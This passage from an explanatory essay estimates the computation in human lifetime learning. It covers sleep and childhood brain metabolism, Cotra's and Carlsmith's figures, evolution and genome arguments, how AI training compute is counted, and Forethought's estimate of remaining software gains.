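(16 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.77) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.92 of the waking rate.

If computation falls in proportion to energy use, sleep lowers the lifetime total by about 8%. The extremes of the glucose measurements give a range of 3% to 11%.

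Computation might fall further than energy use during sleep, because the brain still has to spend energy on upkeep. If signalling takes half of the waking brain's energy and accounts for the whole 30% drop, signalling in non-REM sleep would be 60% below its waking level, and the lifetime total would fall by about 15%. That is less than half the reduction from leaving out sleep altogether.

### How the brain changes during childhood

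The standard calculation applies a single rate of computation from birth to age 32, though a newborn's brain differs greatly from an adult's. If a child's brain computes much more or less than an adult's, the total will be wrong even if the adult rate and the number of years are right.

PET studies suggest that children's brains are unusually active. According to *A critical period of brain development* (1998), glucose use in the cortex rises from birth until about age 4, when it is more than twice the adult level. It stays there until about 10 and returns to the adult level by 16 to 18. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014) estimates that the brain's glucose use peaks in childhood at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014), a press release about that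 research, puts the peak at age 5 and adds that the body almost stops growing when the brain is developing fastest.

The effect on the lifetime total is modest, because the peak lasts only part of childhood. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* (Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues, 2018) lists the glucose measurements behind the claim that children use twice as much as adults. The measurements come from a study by Harry Chugani and colleagues of 29 children and seven young adults. Because researchers rarely scan healthy children this way, the study used children who had all had brief neurological problems, but the investigators considered them reasonably representative.

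| Age in years | Glucose use, in micromoles per gram of brain per minute | Relative to adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.204 | 0.84 |
| 1–2 | 0.274 | 1.13 |
| 3–8 | 0.481 | 1.98 |
| 9–15 | 0.392 | 1.61 |
| 19–30 | 0.243 | 1.00 |

Weighting each rate by the number of years it covers, and using the adult rate from age 16, gives an average over 30 years of

(1 × 0.84 + 2 × 1.13 + 6 × 1.98 + 7 × 1.61 + 14 × 1.00) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.34.

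If computation is proportional to glucose use, the lifetime total is about a third (0.13 OOMs) higher than the adult rate implies. The true correction would be a little smaller, because the glucose rates are per gram and the brain doesn't reach its adult volume until about age 6.

It may be smaller still, because Benveniste and colleagues doubt that children's brains use so much glucose. Other researchers had found that young children's brains use about a third more glucose than their oxygen use can account for. If the brain turned all the extra glucose into tissue, it would double in size within a month. If it released the extra glucose as lactate, a product of burning glucose without oxygen, lactate should build up. The team measured lactate in the brains of 65 anaesthetised children aged 2 to 7 and found an average of less than 0.3 millimoles per litre. The lactate explanation would require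 at least 46 if lactate left the brain at the adult rate.

They suspect the conversion factor that turns a PET signal into a rate of glucose use. Chugani's team used 0.42, but later estimates for adults are between 0.65 and 0.85. Using 0.80 would lower the reported childhood peak from 0.58 to 0.30 micromoles per gram per minute, close to normal adult values. But this doesn't fully explain the twofold difference between children and adults. Chugani's team used the same factor for both, so correcting it would shrink the ratio only if the right factor differs with age.

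Other measurements point to a smaller difference. *Imaging insights of FDG-PET from neonates to infants* puts the childhood peak in glucose use only about 30% above the adult level. A study that Benveniste and colleagues cite measured oxygen use, which doesn't depend on the disputed factor, and found it was 24% higher in nine children aged 3 to 11 than in 12 adults. Raising the rate by 24% from age 3 through age 11 would add 7% to a 30-year total.

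Synapse counts provide another check, because the mechanistic method multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach them. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, gathered published figures for synapse density and glucose use at different ages. In the human frontal cortex, relative to adults, they were:

| Age | Synapse density | Glucose use |
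|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 14 months | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| 3.5 years | 1.54 | 2.07 |
| 12 years | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 1.52 |

Children have more synapses than adults because the brain makes a surplus early in life and later prunes it. If each synapse always received the same number of spikes per second, and synapse density reached its adult level at 18, the total number of spikes received per second would average about 19% above the adult level over 30 years. The timing varies between regions. Synapse density in the visual cortex was already 77% above the adult level at age 1.

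The number of spikes per synapse may change as well. Karbowski found that glucose use per synapse stays roughly constant as mammals develop, although in two of the three human regions he examined it rose well above its usual level between the ages of about 3 and 15. He also inferred firing rates by fitting a model of the brain's energy use to the data. In the human frontal cortex, the best fit had neurons firing faster when synapses were denser, but in the visual cortex the best fit was a constant firing rate. Applying the frontal cortex relationship would raise the 30-year average to about 1.5 times the adult level. However, because the firing rates are inferred from glucose use, any errors in the PET measurements would affect them too.

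Energy use and synapse counts are imperfect guides to useful computation, because a growing brain spends energy on building itself and some of the connections it later prunes may never have contributed much. The estimates for childhood raise the total by between 7% and about 50%, and sleep lowers it by roughly 10%. With an 8% reduction for sleep and an increase of 7% or 34% for childhood, 30 years is equivalent to 9.3e8 to 1.2e9 seconds at the waking adult rate. The round figure of 1e9 falls inside that range, although Cotra and Forethought reached it without making either adjustment.

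### Which years matter most

People might learn far more in some years than in others, even if the brain worked at the same rate throughout. Commenters on an online forum discussed this in response to Forethought's claim that AI training could become much more efficient than human learning. Forethought bases that claim partly on the fact that people spend little of their time on focused study.

One commenter objected that better schooling wouldn't greatly reduce the total learning a person needs, because children spend at least 10% of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and evolution has already made the first year or two of learning close to as efficient as it can. As evidence, the commenter cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has described similarities between young children and chimpanzees. The commenter thought learning at around age 10 could probably improve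 a great deal, because it depends more on culture, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The commenter also guessed that the first two years contain more of the valuable learning than others in the discussion believed.

Another commenter rejected both the evidence and the guess, arguing that the comparisons that made humans and chimpanzees look alike were misleading because they set unusually able chimpanzees against fairly average people. The commenter also argued that human evolution had not reached an equilibrium, so even early learning could have room to improve. The commenter thought the most valuable learning was spread over the first 25 years, particularly from ages 2 to 7 and 13 to 25.

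Neither view changes how many seconds belong in the lifetime total, because later learning builds on earlier learning. A 25-year-old couldn't have skipped the years from 7 to 13 and still become an engineer. The dispute affects how much of the total a better learner could avoid. Suppose the first two years can't be shortened, but everything after them can be compressed to almost nothing. Two years is 6.3e7 seconds, so a learner with a brain's computing rate would still need about 6e22 FLOP, and cutting out wasted time could improve on a 30-year education by at most a factor of 15. If instead the 17 years that the second commenter singled out were incompressible, the maximum gain would be less than a factor of two. But that commenter called those years valuable and still expected large improvements to be possible in them.

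Brain measurements don't show whether infancy matters most for learning. Glucose use is below the adult level in the first year and peaks between about ages 4 and 10, but it reflects how active the brain is, not how much is learned. An hour in which a baby works out that hidden objects still exist may contribute more to adult ability than many hours of higher brain activity later on. Researchers would need to measure how much each period of learning contributes, and neither commenter cited an experiment that does so.

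## Why do the totals run from 1e21 to 1e27 FLOP?

Most of the spread comes from the brain rate. If learning takes 1e9 seconds, the two ends of Carlsmith's main range give

1e13 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e22 FLOP

1e17 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e26 FLOP.

The total falls by about another factor of ten, to roughly 1e21 FLOP, if either the brain's rate or the learning time is lower. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina gives a brain rate as low as 1e12 FLOP/s, which comes to 1e21 FLOP over 1e9 seconds. Alternatively, keeping the rate at 1e13 FLOP/s but counting only eight hours a day for 15 years gives 1.6e8 seconds and a total of 1.6e21 FLOP.

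A total of 1e27 FLOP requires a rate near 1e18 FLOP/s, because at 1e17 FLOP/s it would take 1e10 seconds, or 317 years, which is longer than anyone lives. A rate that high can come from simulating a brain with every synapse updated each millisecond, or from counting the FLOP/s of enough AI chips to match the brain's memory. Carlsmith saw no need for the constant updating and put little weight on comparisons with chips, so anyone who uses 1e27 has to set aside his judgement on at least one of these points.

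Totals outside the range are possible. Carlsmith didn't rule out rates above 1e21 FLOP/s, and 1e21 FLOP/s over 1e9 seconds is 1e30 FLOP, a thousand times the top of the range. But he found very low rates easier to argue for than very high ones, so someone who trusts his judgement should take totals below 1e22 at least as seriously as totals above 1e26.

### How much each factor contributes

A short calculation shows how much more of the uncertainty comes from the rate than from the learning time. Suppose both are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The true value of each is then as likely to be at least ten times the middle estimate as it is to be a tenth of it or less. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that the rate lies within a 4-OOM range, such as 1e13 to 1e17, and a 90% chance that the learning time lies within a 1-OOM range.

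Learning time accounts for about one OOM of the range in the totals. Excluding the figure of 10,000 hours of practice, plausible estimates of that time run from 1.6e8 to 1.2e9 seconds, a spread of 0.9 OOMs.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log10(total) = log10(rate) + log10(time)

When two independent quantities add, their variances add too. Variance is a measure of spread, and for a bell curve it is proportional to the square of the width of the 90% range. The width for the total is therefore

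√(4² + 1²) = √17 ≈ 4.1 OOMs.

Uncertainty about the brain's compute rate accounts for about 94% of the variance in the log of the total. Knowing the exact rate would shrink the 90% range from 4.1 orders of magnitude to 1, while knowing exactly how many seconds to count would shrink it only to 4.0.

It is reasonable to treat uncertainty about the brain's computation as independent of uncertainty about learning time, because finding out how much computation dendrites do wouldn't change estimates of the age at which people become good at their jobs. The two uncertainties also differ in kind. A forecaster can remove much of the disagreement about time by specifying which hours to count, but how much computation it takes to reproduce what a synapse does can't be settled by definition.

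Learning time matters more in comparisons between species. A honeybee matures in about 1e6 seconds, a thousandth of the time a human takes, so the difference in learning time alone changes lifetime compute by 3 orders of magnitude.

### Why multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range

The simplest way to get a range for the total is to multiply the two lowest values, then the two highest. The widths of the two ranges then add, giving 4 + 1 = 5 orders of magnitude instead of 4.1.

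That is too wide for a 90% range because reaching either end requires both numbers to be extreme in the same direction. The rate has a 5% chance of being below its 90% range, and so does the learning time, so the chance that both are is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. An extreme value of one usually comes with a more ordinary value of the other. If the middle estimate is 1e24, the 5-OOM range runs from about 3e21 to 3e26, and the bell-curve calculation gives a 95% chance that the total is inside it.

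The same calculation gives a 98% chance that the total is between 1e21 and 1e27 FLOP, which is far too confident. It treats 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s as a 90% range for the rate, but Carlsmith gave probabilities for 1e15 and 1e21 FLOP/s, not for that range. It also implies a chance of less than one in a million that the rate is above 1e21 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith said only that the chance was below 10%. A bell curve is good enough to show that the rate matters far more than the time, but it is a poor guide to how likely a total of 1e30 FLOP is.

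The range from 1e21 to 1e27 FLOP covers the totals that different methods and counting rules can produce, and is not a confidence interval. Totals near the middle fit most of the evidence, while those at either end depend on particular choices, such as counting operations at silent synapses.

The totals span a factor of a million, from 1e21 to 1e27 FLOP, because nobody knows the figure for even a typical person. Differences between people would explain little of this range. A rough calculation by Forethought equates doubling the computation in lifetime learning with about 30 IQ points. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130, and that 60-point spread would correspond to only a fourfold difference in computation.

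### Published totals

Published figures span much less than the full range. The usual figure is 1e24 FLOP. The clearest exception is a 2022 forecast on an online forum, which put humans at 1e25 in a ranking of animals and AI systems by the computation each had used to learn.

| Estimate | Brain rate (FLOP/s) | Learning time | Total (FLOP) | Where the rate came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1e15 | 1e9 seconds, about 32 years | 1e24 | Carlsmith |
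| Byrnes, 2021, explaining Cotra's figure | 1e15 | 30 years, rounded to 1e9 seconds | 1e24 | Carlsmith |
| Forum forecast, 2022 | 1e16 | 1e9 seconds, about 30 years | 1e25 | The forecaster's own calculation from synapses |
| Forethought, 2025 | 1e15 | 30 years, rounded to 1e9 seconds | 1e24 | Carlsmith |

The 2022 forecast differs from the others because of how it converts the brain's activity into FLOP. The forecaster started with about 2e14 synapses, each receiving roughly one spike a second, and rounded the result to 1e14 operations a second. Over 1e9 seconds, that gives 1e23 operations, ten times less than the standard total. But most connections in the brain are silent at any moment, while the neural networks of the time processed all their connections at every step. The forecaster therefore estimated that 1e14 operations in the brain were equivalent to perhaps 1e16 in those networks,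 which moved the total from below the standard figure to above it.

The forecaster allowed only about 1 OOM of uncertainty, arguing that the brain's rate couldn't be much higher because it was already near the thermodynamic limits for a 10-watt computer. That range seems too narrow, because even the lower of Carlsmith's energy limits, about 1e19 FLOP/s, would allow a total a thousand times larger than 1e25.

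A more recent guess is lower. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post, Byrnes thinks a single consumer gaming chip could train an AI with human abilities from scratch and run it at human speed. Such a chip performs very roughly 1e14 FLOP/s, so thirty years of training on it would take about 1e23 FLOP, and three years about 1e22. In a reply to the post, Byrnes said his low figure comes mainly from estimating how much computation the brain does. The guess is about what a future AI would need, so it doesn't belong in the table of estimates for people.

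### Why the agreement on 1e24 is weak evidence

The three estimates of 1e24 FLOP agree because each multiplies Carlsmith's central rate by about the same number of seconds. If Carlsmith had settled on 1e16 FLOP/s, all three would instead agree on 1e25 FLOP.

Several of the totals openly rely on Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing rate. In Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith wrote that Cotra's investigation "draws on my analysis". Forethought cites Cotra's report for its total and Carlsmith's for the brain's rate. A commenter on *No human brains are not much more efficient than computers* tells readers to multiply Carlsmith's estimates by roughly a billion seconds. Another forum writer, arguing that a pause in AI development would be hard to sustain, reached 1e24 FLOP by assuming Carlsmith's median.

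An estimate can also lose its caveats as people repeat it. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough, and Cotra introduced her multiplication with "suppose" and "if". By March 2025, Forethought wrote simply that "human lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP". Someone who read the number there would have had no reason to suspect that it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

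*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) keeps the uncertainty by using Carlsmith's whole range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP for each second of brain activity. It estimates how large an AI model might have to be to match what a brain does in one second. Assuming about 10 FLOP per parameter each time the model runs, it gets 1e12 to 1e16 parameters, so the answer is as uncertain as the brain rate. It doesn't give a lifetime total, but multiplying Carlsmith's range by 1e9 seconds would give 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

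One forum commenter provides a little evidence from outside this chain. The commenter reported spending a few months on the brain-rate question and also arriving at about 1e15 FLOP/s, using different sources and reasoning. Their more exact guess was slightly higher, but below 5e15. This is stronger evidence than another citation of Carlsmith would be, but the commenter had carefully compared their conclusions with Carlsmith's, so it wasn't a blind test, and the comment doesn't include the calculation. The commenter and Carlsmith also both concentrated on spikes, so both estimates will be too low if the brain does most of its computing in some other way.

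The 2022 forecast is independent of Carlsmith's central rate, but it also starts by counting synapses and spikes. Its total is within a factor of ten of the others, which suggests that people who count this way get similar answers. To test the method, researchers would need different evidence, such as an experiment showing how much a single neuron can compute.

### Why Cotra's forecast centres on 1e27

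The 1e27 FLOP sometimes quoted for Cotra's lifetime anchor is also the top of the range for human learning, but the two numbers measure different things.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI by multiplying two probability distributions. The first, for human lifetime learning, is centred on 1e24 FLOP. All its spread comes from the brain's computation rate, because she held the time fixed at 1e9 seconds. The second is a multiplier that allows for machines being less efficient, with a median of about 1,000.

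If human lifetime learning took 1e27 FLOP, the top of the range, the brain would need about 1e18 FLOP/s. In Cotra's forecast, the brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s, and the extra factor of 1,000 applies to the machine. Byrnes calls this factor the "computer-vs-brain inefficiency factor" and thinks it should be far below 1, but he starts from the same 1e24 FLOP for the person. He and Cotra can therefore disagree enormously about AI while using the same figure for human learning.

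Most of the spread in her forecast comes from doubt about how well machines will learn, not from uncertainty about the brain. She gave the second distribution a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs, while a bell curve with a 90% range of 4 OOMs, like the one assumed above for the brain rate, has a standard deviation of about 1.2 OOMs.

Cotra's report also includes a figure of about 1e16 FLOP per second, which is easy to mistake for a brain estimate. It is the compute she assumed, for most of her other anchors, that a transformative model would use to think at human speed. She set it at ten times her central estimate for the brain, again to allow for less efficient machines. Multiplying it by 1e9 seconds gives 1e25 FLOP, the same total as the 2022 forecast, but that total would describe a machine running at human speed for 32 years.

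Treating a machine's compute as a person's would spoil the comparison between them. In Forethought's standard case, using Cotra's 1e27 FLOP as the human figure would shrink the gap from 4 OOMs to 1, because 3 OOMs of the inefficiency that the comparison is supposed to measure would be counted as human compute.

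## What does the lifetime figure leave out?

The lifetime total leaves out the evolution that shaped a newborn's brain and the work of the people whose discoveries the child learns at school. Cotra's factor of 1,000 for less efficient machines partly accounts for evolution, because a baby starts life with advantages that an untrained AI model lacks.

### Why Cotra added three orders of magnitude

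Cotra gave four reasons for thinking a machine would need well over 1e24 FLOP. One was that AI systems had already trained on far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 had 100 lifetimes of reading, AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had 200. None of these systems was close to transforming the world, and she didn't expect larger ones to need much less data.

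Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that she had still seen little evidence of AI learning as efficiently as people do. A model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime would have been such evidence. But she had also come to think that the first transformative models might not need to learn that efficiently if they could speed up AI research without doing so.

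Another reason was that a model's size affects its training cost twice:

**Training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds of experience**

A model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much computation to process each second of experience, and it also needs more experience. Cotra assumed that the data required grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so total training compute would be 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63, times larger. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result, data grows in direct proportion to parameters, so the total would be 100 times larger. Cotra expected a transformative model to use ten times as much computation per second as the brain, so training it would take about two OOMs more compute than the lifetime figure.

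Cotra also drew on Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human-made versions tended to be 1 to 3 OOMs worse in the energy they take to run and 3 to 5 OOMs worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra thought that a brain's FLOP/s was more like the energy needed to run a technology and its lifetime FLOP more like the cost of manufacturing one, so the larger penalty seemed the better guide.

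Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, the structure of language, and how objects move. Engineers might be able to build the same expectations into a model, but finding out how would take computation. Otherwise, the model would have to catch up by learning more at the start.

These reasons overlap, so their sizes can't be added. For example, large models need a lot of data, which is part of why AI systems train on so many lifetimes of experience. Cotra wrote that she settled on a median of 3 OOMs "somewhat arbitrarily".

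The comparison with manufactured goods looks weakest. In 2026 *Open Thread 422* on Astral Codex Ten passed on a comment from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who pointed out that such comparisons are poor evidence about the state of AI in any particular year. Comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, would have given much the same penalty 20 years before Cotra's report or 20 years after it, however much learning algorithms improved in between. He was criticising a related estimate in her report, that machines were about 2.5 OOMs worse than the brain, but the objection applies equally to the manufacturing comparison behind the 3 OOMs. It doesn't affect her point about data, which was based on the AI systems of the time.

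Byrnes objects to the same comparison for a different reason. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need, so adding a penalty for human engineering counts the engineering twice. A computer might even need less, since a programmer can write one line that calculates a sine wave where a brain uses 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm. This is a good argument against a penalty for running brain-like software on chips, but a weaker one against a penalty for learning, because a machine could match the brain's rate and still need 100 times as many seconds of experience. Byrnes avoids that problem by assuming that future AI will use a learning algorithm like the brain's.

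Of Cotra's four reasons, only the one about babies points to something missing from the human total. The other three describe ways machines are inefficient, so they belong on the AI's side of the comparison.

### Adding evolution's computation

If a newborn's brain already contains the results of a long evolutionary search, one could argue that the total should include the computation used in that search. Cotra estimated this amount in her evolution anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in nervous systems at any moment.

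Animals split from other complex life about 6e8 years ago, which she rounds to 1e16 seconds. For the second number, she assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. Some 1e21 nematodes are alive at any time, and she allowed each of them 1e4 FLOP/s:

1e21 × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

1e16 s × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP.

The combined compute of all human brains alive in 2020 was about 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than that of the worms. Cotra spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other and expected that more research could easily improve its inputs.

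*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 mentorship project, takes a different approach. It starts from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and converts it into computation. The result is 6e40 FLOP at the human brain's efficiency and 2e40 FLOP at the whole body's. Ahuja and Schmidt propose the lower figure as a new upper bound, a change of only 0.7 OOMs. They had first hoped to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, which Cotra's total omits, but made little progress.

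Either figure would be far larger than the lifetime total. If the human side counts as 1e41 FLOP, an AI that takes 1e28 FLOP to train comes out 13 OOMs more efficient than a person. Even if the 1e41 FLOP were divided equally among the roughly 1e11 people who have ever lived, each person's share would be 1e30 FLOP, a million times what a brain computes in a lifetime.

A total this large reflects evolution's wastefulness more than the difficulty of producing intelligence. AlphaStar's training used as much computation as the ancestral nervous systems in Cotra's estimate performed in about a hundredth of a second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution used, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Cotra also notes that habitats determine how many animals there are, so evolution could not adjust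 population sizes to save computation, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

### What a genome can hold

Some neuroscientists nevertheless think that evolution gave people something AI lacks. According to an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on the work of one of them, Anthony Zador, GPT-3 is missing a genome and the millions of years it took to form.

Byrnes accepts that the genome matters, but in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* he compares it to the code for training and running a model, and evolution to the engineers who write that code. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. On this view, evolution's 1e41 FLOP is research compute used to invent a learning algorithm, which nobody includes when they state a model's training compute.

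The genome is too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain. Each base pair can take four values, so it stores two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6e9 bits, or 7.5e8 bytes. (Forethought uses a rounder limit of about 1e9 bits.) An adult brain has at least 1e14 synapses. If each stores one byte, together they hold 8e14 bits, more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome has room for a plan of the brain and rules for how the connections change, and experience has to supply most of the rest.

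The human genome's 6e9 bits are too few to write an adult's knowledge into a newborn's synapses, but they are a lot by the standards of software. Microsoft's GPT-C, a 2020 model that completes programmers' code, has about 3.7e8 parameters, which at one byte each would fill only half of the genome. Capacity is a poor measure of inherited knowledge, because much of the genome has to build the rest of the body and a mouse's genome is about the same size as ours. Still, the genome has room for more than just a learning rule.

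A short design can also take a lot of computation to find. A 128-bit password fits on one line, but guessing it by trial and error could take about 1e38 attempts. So we can't conclude from the genome's size that its contents took little computation to find. Byrnes argues for that separately, on the grounds that learning algorithms rest on a few general principles that people can work out, such as the fact that patterns tend to recur. He notes that people wrote every part of AlphaStar's learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some adjustable settings.

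If he is right, engineers can replace evolution very cheaply. Suppose 1,000 researchers work for ten years. At 1e15 FLOP/s, their brains perform

1,000 × 3.2e8 s × 1e15 FLOP/s = 3.2e26 FLOP,

about 3% of a 1e28 FLOP training run. Adding the researchers' own upbringing, at 1e24 FLOP each, brings the total to 13%.

Cotra was less confident that researchers could soon match what the genome does. Her genome anchor assumes that a transformative model has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Each parameter would have to guide millions of operations per second of thought, whereas a parameter in an ordinary neural network guides perhaps 1 to 100 operations each time the network runs. She thought designing such a compact model would require much more knowledge of how brains develop.

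She also had a test of whether automated training could find one. A mouse-sized brain might need 1e11 FLOP/s, and she allowed one hour-long learning task for each of 7.5e8 parameters:

1e11 FLOP/s × 3,600 s × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP.

That would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to train models that could pick up complex new games within minutes, so she took the low price as evidence against the hypothesis. The result counts against finding a genome-like program cheaply by automated search. It is weaker evidence against people designing one, which is what Byrnes expects.

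The genome reply is a good enough reason to leave 1e41 FLOP out of a training total, but newborns still inherit expectations that help them learn. If a brain without those expectations needed one extra lifetime of learning, the human figure would double to 2e24 FLOP and the gap in the standard case would fall from 4 OOMs to 3.7. If it needed 1,000 extra lifetimes, the figure would rise to about 1e27 FLOP and the gap would fall to 1 OOM. Nobody has measured how much extra learning such a brain would need, and the amount could matter as much as the uncertainty about the brain rate.

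### Teaching and culture

A student can learn calculus in a year because other people spent their lives inventing it. Someone who grew up with no teachers, books or language would use roughly the same 1e24 FLOP and finish with far less ability, so the figure is the compute needed to become an expert when the expertise already exists.

The computation in teachers' brains adds little. Suppose a child has one adult's full attention for four hours a day over 18 years. That is about 9.5e7 seconds, which at the standard rate adds 9.5e22 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime total. School adds less per child because a teacher divides her time among a whole class.

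Discovering what teachers pass on took much more compute than one lifetime of learning. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* estimates that each person takes in about 1e15 bits of sensory data, and that all the people who have ever lived took in about 1e26. The commenter says humanity has condensed this experience into about 1e12 bits of text, from which an educated person absorbs perhaps 1e10. Dividing 1e26 by 1e15 gives 1e11 lives, which at 1e24 FLOP each total 1e35 FLOP. This overstates the compute needed to produce culture, since many of those people died young and few of them discovered anything that a student now learns. Even a millionth of it would be 1e29 FLOP, well above both figures in the standard comparison.

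AI developers also benefit from earlier discoveries. A language model trains on text by people who had already made them, and neither its training compute nor a student's lifetime total includes those people's work. Counting that work only for the student would make machines look far more efficient than they are. A fair comparison leaves it out of both totals but includes the computation each learner uses to absorb the discoveries.

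Culture also weakens the case for counting evolution's computation as part of human learning. Byrnes describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which early humans had no reason to share ideas unless others listened, or to listen unless others shared them. Evolution may therefore have taken so long partly because early humans had no culture to learn from. AI has had human culture to learn from since the start, and because people wrote its training text, it also inherits some of what evolution built into human minds.

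People and AIs can both learn from what others have written down, but an AI that already knows all of it has to make discoveries for itself. The computation a student needs to learn known results is a poor guide to how much those discoveries would require.

### Which costs to count for the AI

The standard gap of 4 OOMs compares one successful person with one successful training run. AI companies also use compute to test ideas, generate training data, and do training runs that fail. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. If Forethought's 1e28 FLOP covers only the final run, and the same ratio held for the future AI, counting all of this compute would raise the AI's total to 1e29 FLOP and the gap to 5 OOMs. This is a rough guide, because Epoch's estimate covers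 one company in one year and measures dollars rather than FLOP.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies a smaller adjustment. It projects that a leading company will devote about 20% of its computation to training runs, 20% to generating synthetic data (training material that AI models produce), and 35% to research experiments. Adding the synthetic data to the training runs doubles the computation counted, and adding the experiments as well brings the total to 3.75 times that of the training runs alone.

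Engineers find good learning algorithms through experiments and failed runs, which are therefore closer to evolution's search than to a person's education. A forecaster who leaves out evolution should also leave out experiments and failed runs. Failed runs also resemble people who try to become experts and don't succeed. If only one trainee in 100 became good enough to do AI research, counting all 100 trainees' learning toward the successful one would raise the human total to 1e26 FLOP. That would overstate the total, because the other 99 also learned many useful things.

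Regulators have also had to decide what counts as training compute. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI include an annex on the subject, because EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

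The EU also has a rule for distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers must count the computation used to train the original model as well as the distillation. If a company trains a model with 1e28 FLOP and then distils it into a smaller one with 1e26, the smaller model seems only 2 OOMs less efficient than a person when the original is left out. Including the original brings the total to 1.01e28 FLOP and the gap to about 4 OOMs.

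Strict consistency would then require adding the teachers' education to a student's total, and their teachers' education to theirs, eventually including the compute that went into developing culture. But there is a practical reason to treat students and distilled models differently. A person can learn a little from each of many teachers, who also use their knowledge for other things. A distilled model may get nearly all its ability from one predecessor that took a lot of compute to train, so leaving out that predecessor would omit most of the learning.

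| Counted for the person | Counted for the AI | AI total ÷ human total | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | Final training run | 1e28 ÷ 1e24 | 4.0 |
| One lifetime | Final run and synthetic data | 2e28 ÷ 1e24 | 4.3 |
| One lifetime | Final run, synthetic data and experiments | 3.75e28 ÷ 1e24 | 4.6 |
| One lifetime | All research computing, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio | 1e29 ÷ 1e24 | 5.0 |
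| One lifetime | Distilled model without the original | 1e26 ÷ 1e24 | 2.0 |
| 100 trainees for each expert | Final training run | 1e28 ÷ 1e26 | 2.0 |
| An equal share of evolution | Final training run | 1e28 ÷ 1e30 | −2.0 |
| All past human lives | Final training run | 1e28 ÷ 1e35 | −7.0 |
| All of evolution | Final training run | 1e28 ÷ 1e41 | −13.0 |

Synthetic data is the hardest item to account for. Generating it resembles a teacher preparing lessons, but counting that work would add little to a person's total and could double an AI's. Developers may also generate far more data than they use, or reuse one batch for several models, so it isn't obvious how much of the computation to count toward each model. Forethought suggests treating synthetic data as a form of software progress, since it is a way to get better results from a fixed supply of computation. That works only if the computation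 used to generate the data comes out of the same fixed supply. Otherwise a company could double its computation, use the extra to generate data, and record the improvement as a gain in efficiency.

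## How does the lifetime figure become an estimate of remaining software gains?

Forecasters use the lifetime figure as a milestone partway between ASARA, AI that can fully automate AI research, and the effective limits of software. Forethought's paper of August 2025, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the distance on each side of the milestone and adds the two. The sum is the headroom, the number of OOMs by which software could improve after ASARA without any new chips:

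**Headroom = gap from ASARA to human learning + gap from human learning to effective limits**

(2 to 6) + (4 to 10) = 6 to 16 OOMs.

Software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient, a gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson and Houlden treat each OOM as a year's worth of AI progress because effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year.

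People show that the learning efficiency at the end of the first gap is possible. Nobody has seen a learner much more efficient than a person, so any estimate of the second gap is mostly guesswork.

### From ASARA to human learning

Davidson and Houlden credit the researcher Carl Shulman with the argument for the first gap. They assume that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI estimated the biggest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. The standard gap of 4 OOMs would fall to 2, the bottom of their range, if either ASARA's training or human learning took 1e26 FLOP.

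Forethought chose its assumption that ASARA matches a human expert per FLOP to fit a more exact definition of ASARA, as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour. Suppose the company runs ASARA on the same computing power it used for training, 1e21 FLOP/s, and each human-equivalent needs 1e15 FLOP/s:

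1e21 ÷ 1e15 = 1e6 human-equivalents.

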